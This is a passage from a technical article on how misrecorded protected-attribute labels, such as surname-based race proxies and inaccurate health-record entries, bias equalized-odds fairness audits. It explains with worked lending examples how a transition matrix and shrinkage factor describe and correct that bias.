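# Equalized-odds audits with misclassified protected attributes: how the measured gap is biased and how a transition matrix corrects it

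## What an equalized-odds audit measures and where its group labels come from

An equalized-odds audit tests whether a classifier makes mistakes equally often in different groups of people. The classifier is a program that makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan. The groups come from a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as race, ethnicity, or sex on which unequal treatment is unlawful or unwanted. The auditor must know what the classifier decided about each person, what the right decision would have been, and which group the person belongs to. Data sets often have the group wrong for some people. The audit then compares mixtures of the groups, and the measured difference is usually, though not always, too small.

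### Two rates and a gap

Let Y be what was true of the person: Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Y = 0 for one who would not. Let Ŷ be the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance. A is the person's true group, and Â ("A-hat") is the group in the data. A group's true positive rate is the share accepted among its members with Y = 1. Its false positive rate is the share accepted among its members with Y = 0. Equalized odds, a criterion that Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires both rates to be the same in every group. With two groups, coded 0 and 1, that means

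P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Real classifiers rarely satisfy equalized odds exactly, so the auditor measures how far they miss. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, take the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates and the absolute difference between their false positive rates. Auditors commonly report the larger of these two gaps and compare it with a tolerance they set beforehand.

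Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants, 6,000 in a majority group (A = 0) and 2,000 in a minority group (A = 1).

| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| of these, accepted | 3,200 | 600 |
| Would not repay (Y = 0) | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| of these, accepted | 600 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |

The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the summary figure is 20. If the auditor tolerates up to 15 points, the classifier fails. The lender turns away 40% of the minority applicants who would have repaid, twice the share in the majority. (The example grants the auditor a luxury, since a real lender sees repayment only on the loans it made.)

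A group's false positive rate is its number of false positives divided by its number of members with Y = 0. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) prints a formula that divides by everybody in the group instead. In this example, that formula would give 600 out of 6,000 and 200 out of 2,000, which is 10% in both groups, so the measured gap would be zero.

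### Where the recorded group comes from

In practice the auditor has Â, and its reliability depends on who or what filled in the field. The best case is a form that people complete themselves, but even that may lack the right box. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million US patients to answers that the patients, or someone in their household, had given the Census Bureau. The medical record had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients, and the two sources disagreed for 8.0% of the rest.

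An auditor would also want the mismatch rate for each group, because it varies widely around that 8.0%. Among patients whose medical record did name a group, the counts work out to a mismatch of under 2% for people whom the census data had as White, about 14% for Asian people, 43% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and over 99% for people of several races. The errors also lean toward recording patients as White. Two thirds of the mismatched patients were White according to their medical record, but only 15% according to the census data.

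Forms explain a good part of this. About 125,000 patients had one race in the medical record and several in the census data, and 86% of them attended large practices with no multiracial patients on file. Those practices almost certainly used a form or program that accepts only one answer. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (2025) found that 26.8% of 561 patients at a children's hospital in Kansas City had two or more races or ethnicities in a survey, but only 11.6% did in the hospital's records. English data are similar. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (2025) compared four sets of health records with the 2021 census and found at least 96% agreement for White British people, at most 75% for the Mixed category and at most 71% for Other.

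Sometimes a staff member assigns the group label. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) reports that clerks who judged patients by eye or asked without a standard question undercounted some groups, overcounted others and relied on the category "other". In US justice records, officials often enter the label. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found disagreement with census data ranging from 10% in state prison records to 17% in court records.

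A database can also list a person's group without anyone having asked them. The US military's enrolment form for family members has no question on race. McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, found that race was missing for about 63% of family members and mention that the system may have copied some of the remaining entries from the service member.

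An auditor who has people's photographs but no form on which they reported their group can use an image classifier to infer it from their appearance. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, point out that facial analysis in practice reduces gender to how a person presents.

Some errors in group labels are added deliberately to protect privacy. Under local differential privacy, software has a fixed probability of replacing each person's answer with a random one before storing it, so no single entry proves anything about the person. LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues at LinkedIn considered storing those answers this way. They dropped the idea partly because they did not want a permanent table that attached false labels to members. These errors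 are the most convenient kind for an auditor, because the scheme's designer chose the probability and can publish it.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Often the data hold no group at all; US lenders, for instance, may generally not ask for race outside mortgage lending. The auditor then needs a proxy, meaning a rule or model that infers the group from other data. The usual one in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later took up for fair-lending cases. It combines two public tables. One gives P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. The other gives P(g | r), the share of all members of group r who live in area g. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the result as

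P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups r′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, and that 1 in 100,000 of the country's White residents and 4 in 100,000 of its Black residents live in the applicant's neighbourhood. BISG multiplies the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group, so the ratio of White to Black is 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6. This gives the applicant a 27% probability of being White and a 73% probability of being Black.

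By the rules of probability, the second factor should be P(g | r, s), the chance that a member of group r with surname s lives in g. BISG simplifies this to P(g | r), which is correct only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. In practice they are somewhat related. Relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other, and the surname Kim is more common among Asian Americans in Los Angeles's Koreatown than among those elsewhere. Xin and colleagues call the independence assumption often implausible.

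The violation may nevertheless be small. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, turned the names in the Florida and North Carolina voter files into numerical vectors and found that differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in these vectors within a racial group, beyond what chance would produce. A simpler cause of error is that many Black and White Americans share surnames.

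BISG returns probabilities, and most users turn them into labels by assigning each person to the likeliest group. Chasalow and colleagues did this for Florida's registered voters, whose self-reported race is in the voter file. The labels overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2, because labeling counts a voter with a 60% chance of being White as wholly White and ignores the other 40%. Averaging the probabilities instead understated both shares slightly, by 1.4 and 0.8 points, and reduced the mean error over five categories from 2.3 points to 1.0. Averaging does not make an audit reliable, though, because a method can estimate the sizes of groups correctly and the gaps between them incorrectly. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found this for party registration in North Carolina in *Who Gets Counted?*.

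BISG's error rate depends heavily on its inputs. With surnames alone, the software that Pipal and colleagues tested labelled 16.7% of Black voters correctly and 82.0% as White. Adding the census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, raised the correct share to 62.8%. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) added first names and the racial make-up of the census block, and correctly labelled about 77% of Black voters in six southern states.

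In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) directly measured how often BISG labels non-White people White. Among 981,288 voters in three states, BISG did this to 28.0% of the non-White voters, and it returned nothing for about 10% of all voters because their surnames were not in its table. The researchers work for a company and were testing their own model against BISG. They have withdrawn an earlier figure of 41.8%, which came from a separate experiment.

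The next table compares Dasanaike's results with those of McAdam and colleagues for service members and retirees. Each entry is the percentage of people in a self-reported group whose label matches that group.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US military health records | 93 | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| BISG with first names, men | 91.9 | 76.0 | 85.8 | 64.8 |
| BISG with first names, women | 90.6 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 55.2 |

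The military figures count Pacific Islanders with Asian people. Among both men and women, BISG does worst on Asian voters, and it does worse on Asian women than on Asian men, partly because of marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the formula assigns her to his group, and 13.1% of the Asian women in Dasanaike's data shared a surname with a partner of another race. Excluding these women cut the difference between Asian men and women from 9.6 points to 4.9. Old voter files in North Carolina preserve earlier surnames, so Dasanaike could classify the same women under both names. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race, BISG classified 10.9% correctly using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

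BISG's error rate also varies with local income. According to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), BISG mislabels about 40% of Black voters in the poorest parts of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest. This complicates a lending audit because income also affects who gets a loan.

Language models now serve as proxies too, but they bring a different problem because they can leave many people in some groups unlabelled. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, labelled only half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those it labelled. It left 75.0% of Black voters without a label, against 18.2% of Hispanic voters.

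### The transition matrix

All of these errors fit into one table, the transition matrix T. Its rows are the true groups, its columns the recorded ones, and each entry is the probability of that record for a member of that true group. Every row therefore adds up to one. If some people have no label, the table gets an extra column for them. Suppose the lender's records behave like this:

| | Recorded as majority | Recorded as minority |
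| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly majority | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truly minority | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An auditor can obtain T directly from a validation sample, a set of people whose true and recorded groups are both known. Because equalized odds compares groups separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, Awasthi and colleagues allow the error probabilities to differ between the two outcomes. In the lending example they are the same for both. The example also satisfies conditional independence, which means that among applicants with the same true group and outcome, labelling errors are unrelated to whether the applicant was accepted or rejected.

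T gives the probability of the record given the truth. An auditor is more likely to wonder about the reverse, the probability of the truth given the record, and the two can differ widely. Among the lender's applicants who would repay, 400 of the 4,000 majority members and 800 of the 1,000 minority members have the minority label, so 67% of the 1,200 people with that label are true minority members. Among those who would not repay, 200 majority and 800 minority members have the label, so the figure is 80%. T is the same in both cases, but the reverse probabilities differ because the share of minority members differs. An auditor can therefore sometimes carry T over from one population to another, but should not do so with the reverse probabilities.

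In real records, too, the probability of a label given the true group can differ widely from the probability of the true group given the label. In McAdam and colleagues' data, only 13% of the family members who called themselves Hispanic had "Hispanic" in their record, but everyone with that entry was Hispanic (the numbers were small). BISG also outputs a probability of the true group given some evidence, so an auditor cannot copy it directly into T.

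### Whose classification counts as true

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a person's true group, which is usually the group they report for themselves. US federal standards prefer self-report, and McAdam and colleagues treat it as the gold standard. Ouyang and colleagues do not, because the same person's answers can differ between surveys. Of 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a Census Bureau survey from around the same time, 5.1% had different entries in the two. Some of these differences arise because household members answer for one another, and people also change how they identify. Some apparent errors in a record may therefore come from inconsistency in the answers the auditor checks it against.

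For some audits, self-report is the wrong standard. Dong and Wang argue that the relevant attribute depends on how the discrimination would work. In a job interview, it is the gender the interviewer sees, and in résumé screening, it is the gender the name suggests. A woman called Alex may count as a man in résumé screening and as a woman in an interview. Airbnb chose perceived race to measure how often guests' bookings are accepted.

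The choice changes T even though the data stay the same. If BISG labels an Asian woman Hispanic because she took her husband's surname, Garcia, the label is wrong about how she identifies but may match what a loan officer reading her application would assume. In the lending example, A is the group applicants would report for themselves.

The sharpest dispute is over whether anyone should infer gender at all. Os Keyes, a critic of automatic gender recognition whom Dong and Wang quote, argued in 2018 that no system can assign people a gender without their consent and still include trans people. A wrong guess misgenders someone, which harms transgender people most. Critics hold that a correct guess is also harmful because it treats gender as something others can read from a face or name, regardless of what the person says. The labels are nearly always "man" and "woman". In a 2023 survey of scholars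 that Pipal and colleagues cite, every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

Those who infer gender for measurement reply that much discrimination against women would otherwise go unmeasured, because nobody holds self-reported data. They can add that people who discriminate act on what they perceive, so a nonbinary person whom a harasser takes for a woman is still harassed. Rejecting all inferred labels as invalid also has a political drawback. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated race to detect bias in car loans, companies and politicians who wanted to curb its powers attacked the statistics.

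Dong and Wang call every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender, but they hold that it can still yield valid measurements of discrimination against women. They would permit it only when the findings are about groups, gender is narrowly defined, and no reasonable alternative exists. LinkedIn reached a similar compromise on race. Its system recomputes BISG probabilities for each test, never stores them for individual members, and lets members opt out.

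Separating legitimacy from validity seems right for an equalized-odds audit, but careful labeling cannot remove one limit on validity. If the only labels are "man" and "woman", the transition matrix has a row for nonbinary applicants but no column. Each of them is recorded in one of the other two groups, and no calculation on Â alone can recover their true positive rate. The same problem affects multiracial patients at a practice whose form accepts only one answer.

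## How random labelling errors shrink the measured gap

Labelling errors put some people in the wrong group, and their effect on the measured gap depends on which people are misplaced. In the simplest case, conditional independence, the errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. With two groups, the measured gap then equals the true gap times a number below 1, which the auditor can calculate from the error rates and the group sizes.

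Noise added for privacy meets this condition by design, as long as the classifier never sees the noisy label. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) describe two other cases in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. In the first, a proxy relies on information that is unrelated, within each group and outcome, to what the classifier uses. In the second, crowd workers mislabel people at random at a fixed rate. They call the assumption restrictive, and many real proxies violate it, which can distort the measured gap in ways well beyond shrinking it.

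### A lender with lopsided errors

The lender so far mislabels 10% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. Real labels can be more lopsided. Xin and colleagues assigned 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their likeliest group by first name, surname and ZIP code area. By their counts, this labelled 32% of the Black voters White but only 7% of the White voters Black. (Their accuracy figure of 73.9% for Black voters is the reverse probability, the share of voters with the Black label who are Black.)

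A second lender, which takes the place of the first from here on, has errors of about this size. Its records list 30% of minority applicants as majority and 5% of majority applicants as minority, whatever the outcome. It has 10,000 applicants:

| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| of these, accepted | 3,200 | 600 |
| Would not repay (Y = 0) | 3,000 | 2,000 |
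| of these, accepted | 300 | 400 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |

The true gaps are again 20 and 10 points, but the minority group now has the higher false positive rate. This classifier should fail an audit with a tolerance of 15 points.

The auditor sees only the labels. Among applicants who would repay, the minority label covers 700 of the 1,000 minority members and 200 of the 4,000 majority members. Under conditional independence the classifier accepts 60% of those 700 and 80% of those 200, which makes 580 out of 900, or 64.4%. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

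| | Majority label | Minority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 4,100 | 900 |
| of these, label correct | 3,800 | 700 |
| of these, accepted | 3,220 | 580 |
| Would not repay | 3,450 | 1,550 |
| of these, label correct | 2,850 | 1,400 |
| of these, accepted | 405 | 295 |
| Measured true positive rate | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Measured false positive rate | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The measured gaps are 14.1 and 7.3 points. Both are under 15, and the classifier passes.

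### Why the two gaps shrink by a factor

Take the people with outcome Y = y, and let r₁ and r₀ be the true acceptance rates of groups 1 and 0 among them. Let p₁ = P(A = 1 | Â = 1, Y = y) be the share of people with label 1 who truly belong to group 1, and p₀ = P(A = 0 | Â = 0, Y = y) the corresponding share for label 0. Splitting the people with label 1 by their true group gives their measured rate m₁:

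m₁ = p₁ · P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Â = 1, A = 1) + (1 − p₁) · P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Â = 1, A = 0).

This holds for any labels. Under conditional independence the label makes no difference once the true group and outcome are fixed, so the two probabilities are just r₁ and r₀. Repeating the step for label 0 gives

m₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀,

m₀ = p₀r₀ + (1 − p₀)r₁.

Each measured rate is a weighted average of the true rates. Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms leaves

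m₁ − m₀ = (p₁ + p₀ − 1) · (r₁ − r₀).

Among applicants who would repay, p₁ is 700/900 and p₀ is 3,800/4,100. The factor is therefore 0.778 + 0.927 − 1 = 0.705, and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 14.1. Among those who would not repay, the factor is 0.903 + 0.826 − 1 = 0.729, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.3.

The quantity p₁ + p₀ − 1 equals 1 only if every label is right. If the labels are unrelated to the true groups, p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' shares of the population, which add up to 1, so the quantity is zero. If the labels are worse than random, it is negative, and the measured gap has the wrong sign but is still no larger in magnitude than the true gap. The shrinkage factor is the absolute value of p₁ + p₀ − 1.

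Sampling error aside, a measured gap above the tolerance therefore means that the true gap is above it too, but a measured gap below the tolerance does not show that the true gap is below it. To hold the true gap to a given tolerance, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, hold the measured gap to that tolerance times the factor. For this lender, a tolerance of 15 points becomes 10.6 for the true positive rate and 10.9 for the false positive rate, and the classifier then correctly fails on the true positive rate. The two thresholds differ because minority members make up 20% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would not. Applying one uncorrected tolerance to both measured gaps is therefore stricter on the false positive rate than on the true positive rate.

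The factor does not depend on the classifier, so if the lender tests two classifiers on the same applicants and labels, and conditional independence holds for both, the one with the larger true gap in a given rate also has the larger measured gap. The lender may then be able to use uncorrected labels to choose between classifiers, even when those labels are too inaccurate to decide whether a classifier passes the audit.

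Labelling errors can easily change different models' gaps by different factors, though. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) inferred race from surnames in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The inferred labels made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true. Shrinking both gaps by the same factor could not have reversed their order. The reversal must have had another cause, perhaps that the errors were related to the decisions or that there were more than two groups.

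### Better probabilities and bigger samples do not remove it

Random labelling errors reduce the measured gap by the true gap times the sum of the two mislabelled shares, (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀). For the lender's true positive rate, the reduction is 20 × 0.295, or 5.9 points. Chasalow and colleagues derive the same expression for BISG labels within a single area, assuming that people's names are unrelated to the outcome once race and area are known. They also assume that each person's BISG probabilities are exactly right, but the gap still shrinks because assigning people to their most likely group puts some of them in the wrong one.

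A larger sample does not remove the bias and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 5,000 applicants who would repay, the auditor's 95% interval around the measured gap of 14.1 points runs from about 10.7 to 17.5 and excludes the true gap of 20. In *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, Kurbucz (2026) simulated a related problem, a regression on labels that assign each case to its most likely group. In the main set-up, the intervals were 39% narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value 1% of the time.

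Random labelling errors shrink the measured gap on average, but chance can hide the shrinkage in a small sample. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) point out that a single medical study can still produce a difference that is too large. If the lender had only 500 applicants who would repay, roughly one audit in seven would measure a gap of more than 20 points. An auditor therefore cannot be sure from one small sample that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

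### The same factor from the transition matrix

An auditor who knows the transition matrix rather than p₁ and p₀ can compute the factor from that. Let π be group 1's share of the people with outcome y. Let e₁ be the share of group 1 that the records list as group 0, and e₀ the share of group 0 that they list as group 1. Label 1 then covers a share

q = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀

of these people. It follows that p₁ = π(1 − e₁)/q and p₀ = (1 − π)(1 − e₀)/(1 − q). Putting both into p₁ + p₀ − 1 gives

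shrinkage factor = π(1 − π) · |1 − e₀ − e₁| / (q(1 − q)).

For the lender's applicants who would repay, π is 0.20 and q is 0.18, so the factor is 0.16 × 0.65 / (0.18 × 0.82) = 0.705, as before.

Awasthi and colleagues derived this expression in 2021, in different notation, and called it the distortion factor. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson had already published it in 1968, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, for comparisons such as heart disease among smokers and non-smokers, where a study may list some smokers as non-smokers. Their formula also allows for wrong diagnoses. In an audit, the classifier's decision takes the place of the diagnosis, and the auditor knows that decision for certain, so the terms for wrong diagnoses drop out, leaving the 2021 factor.

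Gullen and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring. An investigator who ignores random errors will understate a difference but not invent one, and if each error rate is below 50%, the group that looks worse is worse. This helps a scientist who is worried about reporting a false discovery, but it is much less useful in an audit, where an understated gap can let a classifier pass when it should fail.

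### Small groups lose most

The factor also depends on the minority group's share of the people with a given outcome. In the next table, only that share changes, while the lender's error rates stay at 30% and 5% and the true gap stays at 20 points.

| Minority share | Minority labels that are correct | Shrinkage factor | Measured gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 90% | 0.73 | 14.6 |
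| 20% | 78% | 0.70 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 42% | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 12% | 0.12 | 2.4 |

If the minority's share is 5%, a group of 1,000 people includes 50 minority members, 35 of whom are labelled as minority. It also includes 950 majority members, and 5% of them, about 48 people, are mislabelled as minority. Most people with the minority label therefore belong to the majority, so the measured minority rate mostly reflects the majority's rate, even though the labels are as accurate within each group as before.

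The overall accuracy of the group labels does not show how much the measured gap shrinks. When the minority share is 1%, the labels are correct for almost 95% of people, compared with 90% of the lender's applicants who would repay, yet the errors shrink the measured gap almost to zero. The auditor should check what share of the people labelled as minority are labelled correctly, separately for each outcome.

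*Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* cites research on adults in which 87% to 95% of White and Black labels were correct, while labels for small groups such as American Indians and Alaska Natives were generally poor. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that wrong labels in Florida greatly changed statewide rates of severe maternal illness only for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose rate came out too high.

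### Uneven errors can do less harm

It seems natural to prefer a proxy that makes mistakes equally often in both groups. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for measuring a gap this can be exactly wrong. Their theorem concerns two groups of equal size and a fixed total number of labelling errors. With π = ½ the factor becomes

|1 − e₀ − e₁| / (1 − (e₀ − e₁)²).

For a given number of errors, e₀ + e₁ is fixed, and so is the numerator. The denominator is smallest when e₀ and e₁ are as far apart as possible. The factor is therefore largest, and the distortion smallest, when all the errors fall on one group, or as many of them as that group has members.

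Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the records contain 400 errors. If 200 people in each group are mislabelled, each label is 80% correct and the factor is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. If all 400 errors instead label members of group 1 as group 0, label 1 covers 600 people, all correctly labelled, so its measured rate is right. Label 0 covers 1,400 people, of whom 1,000, or 71%, belong there, and the factor is 1 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.71.

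When the groups differ in size, the direction of the errors matters too. The lender's records contain 500 errors among the applicants who would repay, 300 from the minority to the majority label and 200 the other way:

| 500 errors among those who would repay | Shrinkage factor | Measured gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All minority members listed as majority | 0.89 | 17.8 |
| 300 minority and 200 majority members | 0.70 | 14.1 |
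| All majority members listed as minority | 0.67 | 13.3 |

An audit would catch this classifier if its proxy missed half the minority but never gave a majority member the minority label, and would pass it if the proxy made just as many mistakes in the opposite direction. Awasthi and colleagues also plot the factor for groups of unequal size, and the best arrangement again makes the errors as one-sided as possible. For an audit of a small group, a proxy that assigns the minority label only when it is nearly certain to be correct may therefore be better than one with more balanced errors.

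In practice, overall accuracy was also a poor guide to how close the measured gap was to the true one. In a 2021 experiment on US census data, Awasthi and colleagues used seven programs to guess people's gender, with 82.7% to 84.5% accuracy. The measured gaps ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, against a true gap of 11.5, and the least accurate program came closest. Six of the seven overstated the gap, which random errors cannot explain. A separate check confirmed that conditional independence clearly failed in these data.

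### Three or more groups

Only some of the comforting features carry over to more than two classes, although Gullen and colleagues thought it likely that they would. With any number of groups, each measured rate is still a weighted average of the true rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest true rates. The measured range (the highest rate minus the lowest) therefore cannot exceed the true range.

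Random labelling errors can widen the gap between two particular groups. Take three groups with true positive rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. The middle group has 700 members, all with the right label, but the records also list 300 members of the lowest group as middle. The measured rate for the middle label is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. The middle group's gap to the top grows from 20 points to 26, while its gap to the bottom shrinks from 20 to 14. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* gives the general rule for errors confined to two of three levels. The difference between those two shrinks unless wrong labels outnumber right ones, but their differences from the third can grow or shrink.

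Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed examples with several levels of exposure to a hazard, where errors in classifying exposure were unrelated to disease. For the intermediate levels, the measured effect could be too large or have the wrong sign. The overall trend could even reverse, so that more exposure seemed to go with less disease.

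Xin and colleagues' voter data contain real examples of both. They matched each voter with the average car-insurance premium for a driver of that age and gender in the same ZIP code. To isolate the effect of mixing, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true group, which guarantees conditional independence, and then averaged the results by label. The table gives each group's extra monthly premium, in dollars, compared with White voters.

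| | By true group | By label, mixing only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 |
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 |

Every measured gap to White voters is smaller than the true gap, but by different amounts. The measured gap is 82% of the true gap for Asian voters and only 53% for "other" voters. Errors in both labels shrink the Black gap. About 22% of the voters labelled Black are White, which lowers that label's average, and about 11% of those labelled White are Black, which raises the White label's average.

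Some comparisons between minority groups go wrong in other ways. The difference between Hispanic voters and the "other" group grows from 1.01 to 1.19 dollars. Asian voters truly pay less than the "other" group, but by label they seem to pay more. (When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums instead of group averages, the measured Black gap rose to 3.421, because the labelling errors were related to prices.)

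Kurbucz shows that the single factor describing this distortion for two groups becomes a matrix for several, and that the matrix can distort some comparisons far more than others. Still, Wang and Gustafson (2014), in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable*, prove an inequality which implies that no transition matrix can increase the variance of the group averages, weighted by group size. Xin and colleagues prove a similar result but require the errors between each pair of groups to balance.

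Whether random errors can overstate the gap depends on how the auditor combines several groups into one figure. Random errors can only understate the range. They can overstate another common measure, the largest difference from a reference group, unless the reference group has the highest or lowest true rate. In the three-group example with the middle group as reference, the true figure is 20 points and the measured figure is 26, so a classifier that should pass at a tolerance of 25 points would fail.

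### When no measured gap means no gap

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) proves that if the measured rates are exactly equal in all recorded groups, the true rates are equal too. The proof assumes that a privacy scheme randomly replaces people's group labels and that the classifier does not use those labels.

To prove this, let P be the matrix of weights in these averages, with one row per recorded group, so that the measured rates equal P times the true rates. Each row sums to 1, so if every true rate is c, every measured rate is also c. Conversely, suppose every measured rate is c. True rates that all equal c would produce this result, and if P is invertible, no other true rates can, so the true rates must all be c.

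The argument requires only conditional independence and an invertible matrix P, so it applies to any labels that meet both conditions, not only those used for privacy. With two groups, P is invertible unless e₀ + e₁ = 1, in which case the labels carry no information.

With more than two groups, the transition matrix can fail to be invertible in ordinary records. Suppose a form has boxes for only two of three groups, and the 200 members of the third group split evenly between them. The two listed groups each have 1,000 members and a true positive rate of 70%, while the third group's rate is 40%. Under either label, the classifier accepts 740 of 1,100 people, or 67.3%, so the measured gap is zero although the true gap is 30 points.

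Even with an invertible matrix, the result applies only to a gap of exactly zero in the whole population. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a small measured gap understates the true one. Suppose a privacy scheme leaves 75% of labels correct in each group and switches the rest, and that the minority makes up 20% of the people with a given outcome. The measured gap is then 0.35 times the true gap, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 7.

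Auditors can still use uncorrected labels in a significance test for whether there is any gap at all. Equal true rates give equal measured rates, so random labelling errors do not cause extra false alarms, but they do make the test miss more real gaps. Wang and Gustafson trace the finding that misclassification reduces the power of significance tests on two-by-two tables to a 1954 paper by the statistician Irwin Bross. Under Wang and Gustafson's formula, which treats the decisions as equally variable in both groups, the lender's auditor needs about 2.2 times as many applicants who would repay as an auditor with perfect labels. At a minority share of 5%, the auditor needs 3.8 times as many.

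Epidemiologists have since come to treat shrinkage as a rule of thumb. Wang and Gustafson note that it is not uncommon for researchers to publish uncorrected results and call them conservative for this reason. The rule requires the errors to be strictly unrelated to the outcome within each true group. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* presents examples where this is only approximately true and the bias may not be toward zero, even when the rule's other conditions hold.

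## How errors tied to the classifier's decisions create, hide or reverse a gap

Conditional independence requires only that, among people with the same true group and outcome, group labels are wrong equally often for the accepted and the rejected. Labels can still be wrong often, and far more often in one group than in another. If error rates differ between the accepted and the rejected, the measured gap can be larger than the true one, appear where there is none, or have the wrong sign.

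### A gap that does not exist

Suppose the lender's classifier accepts 70% of the applicants who would repay in both groups, so the true gap is zero. The records still list 5% of majority applicants as minority, whatever the decision. But they now list 40% of accepted minority applicants as majority, compared with only 10% of rejected minority applicants. A proxy could produce this pattern if it tended to label people in prosperous neighbourhoods as majority.

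| Applicants who would repay | Majority label | Minority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly majority, accepted | 2,660 | 140 |
| Truly majority, rejected | 1,140 | 60 |
| Truly minority, accepted | 280 | 420 |
| Truly minority, rejected | 30 | 270 |
| Measured true positive rate | 71.5% | 62.9% |

The auditor measures a gap of 8.6 points, although the true gap is zero. The 690 correctly labeled minority members have an acceptance rate of only 60.9%, because the errors removed many accepted people and few rejected ones from the group. The 310 mislabeled as majority have a rate of 90.3%, which raises the measured majority rate. A correction that assumed random errors would increase the false gap to about 12 points.

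If the minority's true rate is 72%, the measured rates are 64.7% for the minority label and 71.6% for the majority label. The minority therefore appears to do 6.9 points worse than the majority when it actually does 2 points better. The measured gap would disappear only if the minority's true rate reached about 80%, which is 10 points above the majority's.

The opposite pattern of errors hides a disadvantage. With the earlier true rates of 80% and 60%, if the records list 10% of accepted and 40% of rejected minority applicants as majority, the measured rates are 77.1% and 71.4%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5.7. Random errors left a gap of 14.1 points, even though they affected 30% of these minority applicants, compared with 22% here.

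The derivation of the shrinkage factor assumed that people with the same true group and outcome have the same acceptance rate under either label. To drop that assumption, write r₁₀ for the acceptance rate of group 1 members with label 0, and r₁₁, r₀₁ and r₀₀ likewise, with the true group first. The measured gap is then

m₁ − m₀ = (p₁ + p₀ − 1)(r₁ − r₀) + D, where

D = p₁(r₁₁ − r₁) + (1 − p₁)(r₀₁ − r₀) − p₀(r₀₀ − r₀) − (1 − p₀)(r₁₀ − r₁).

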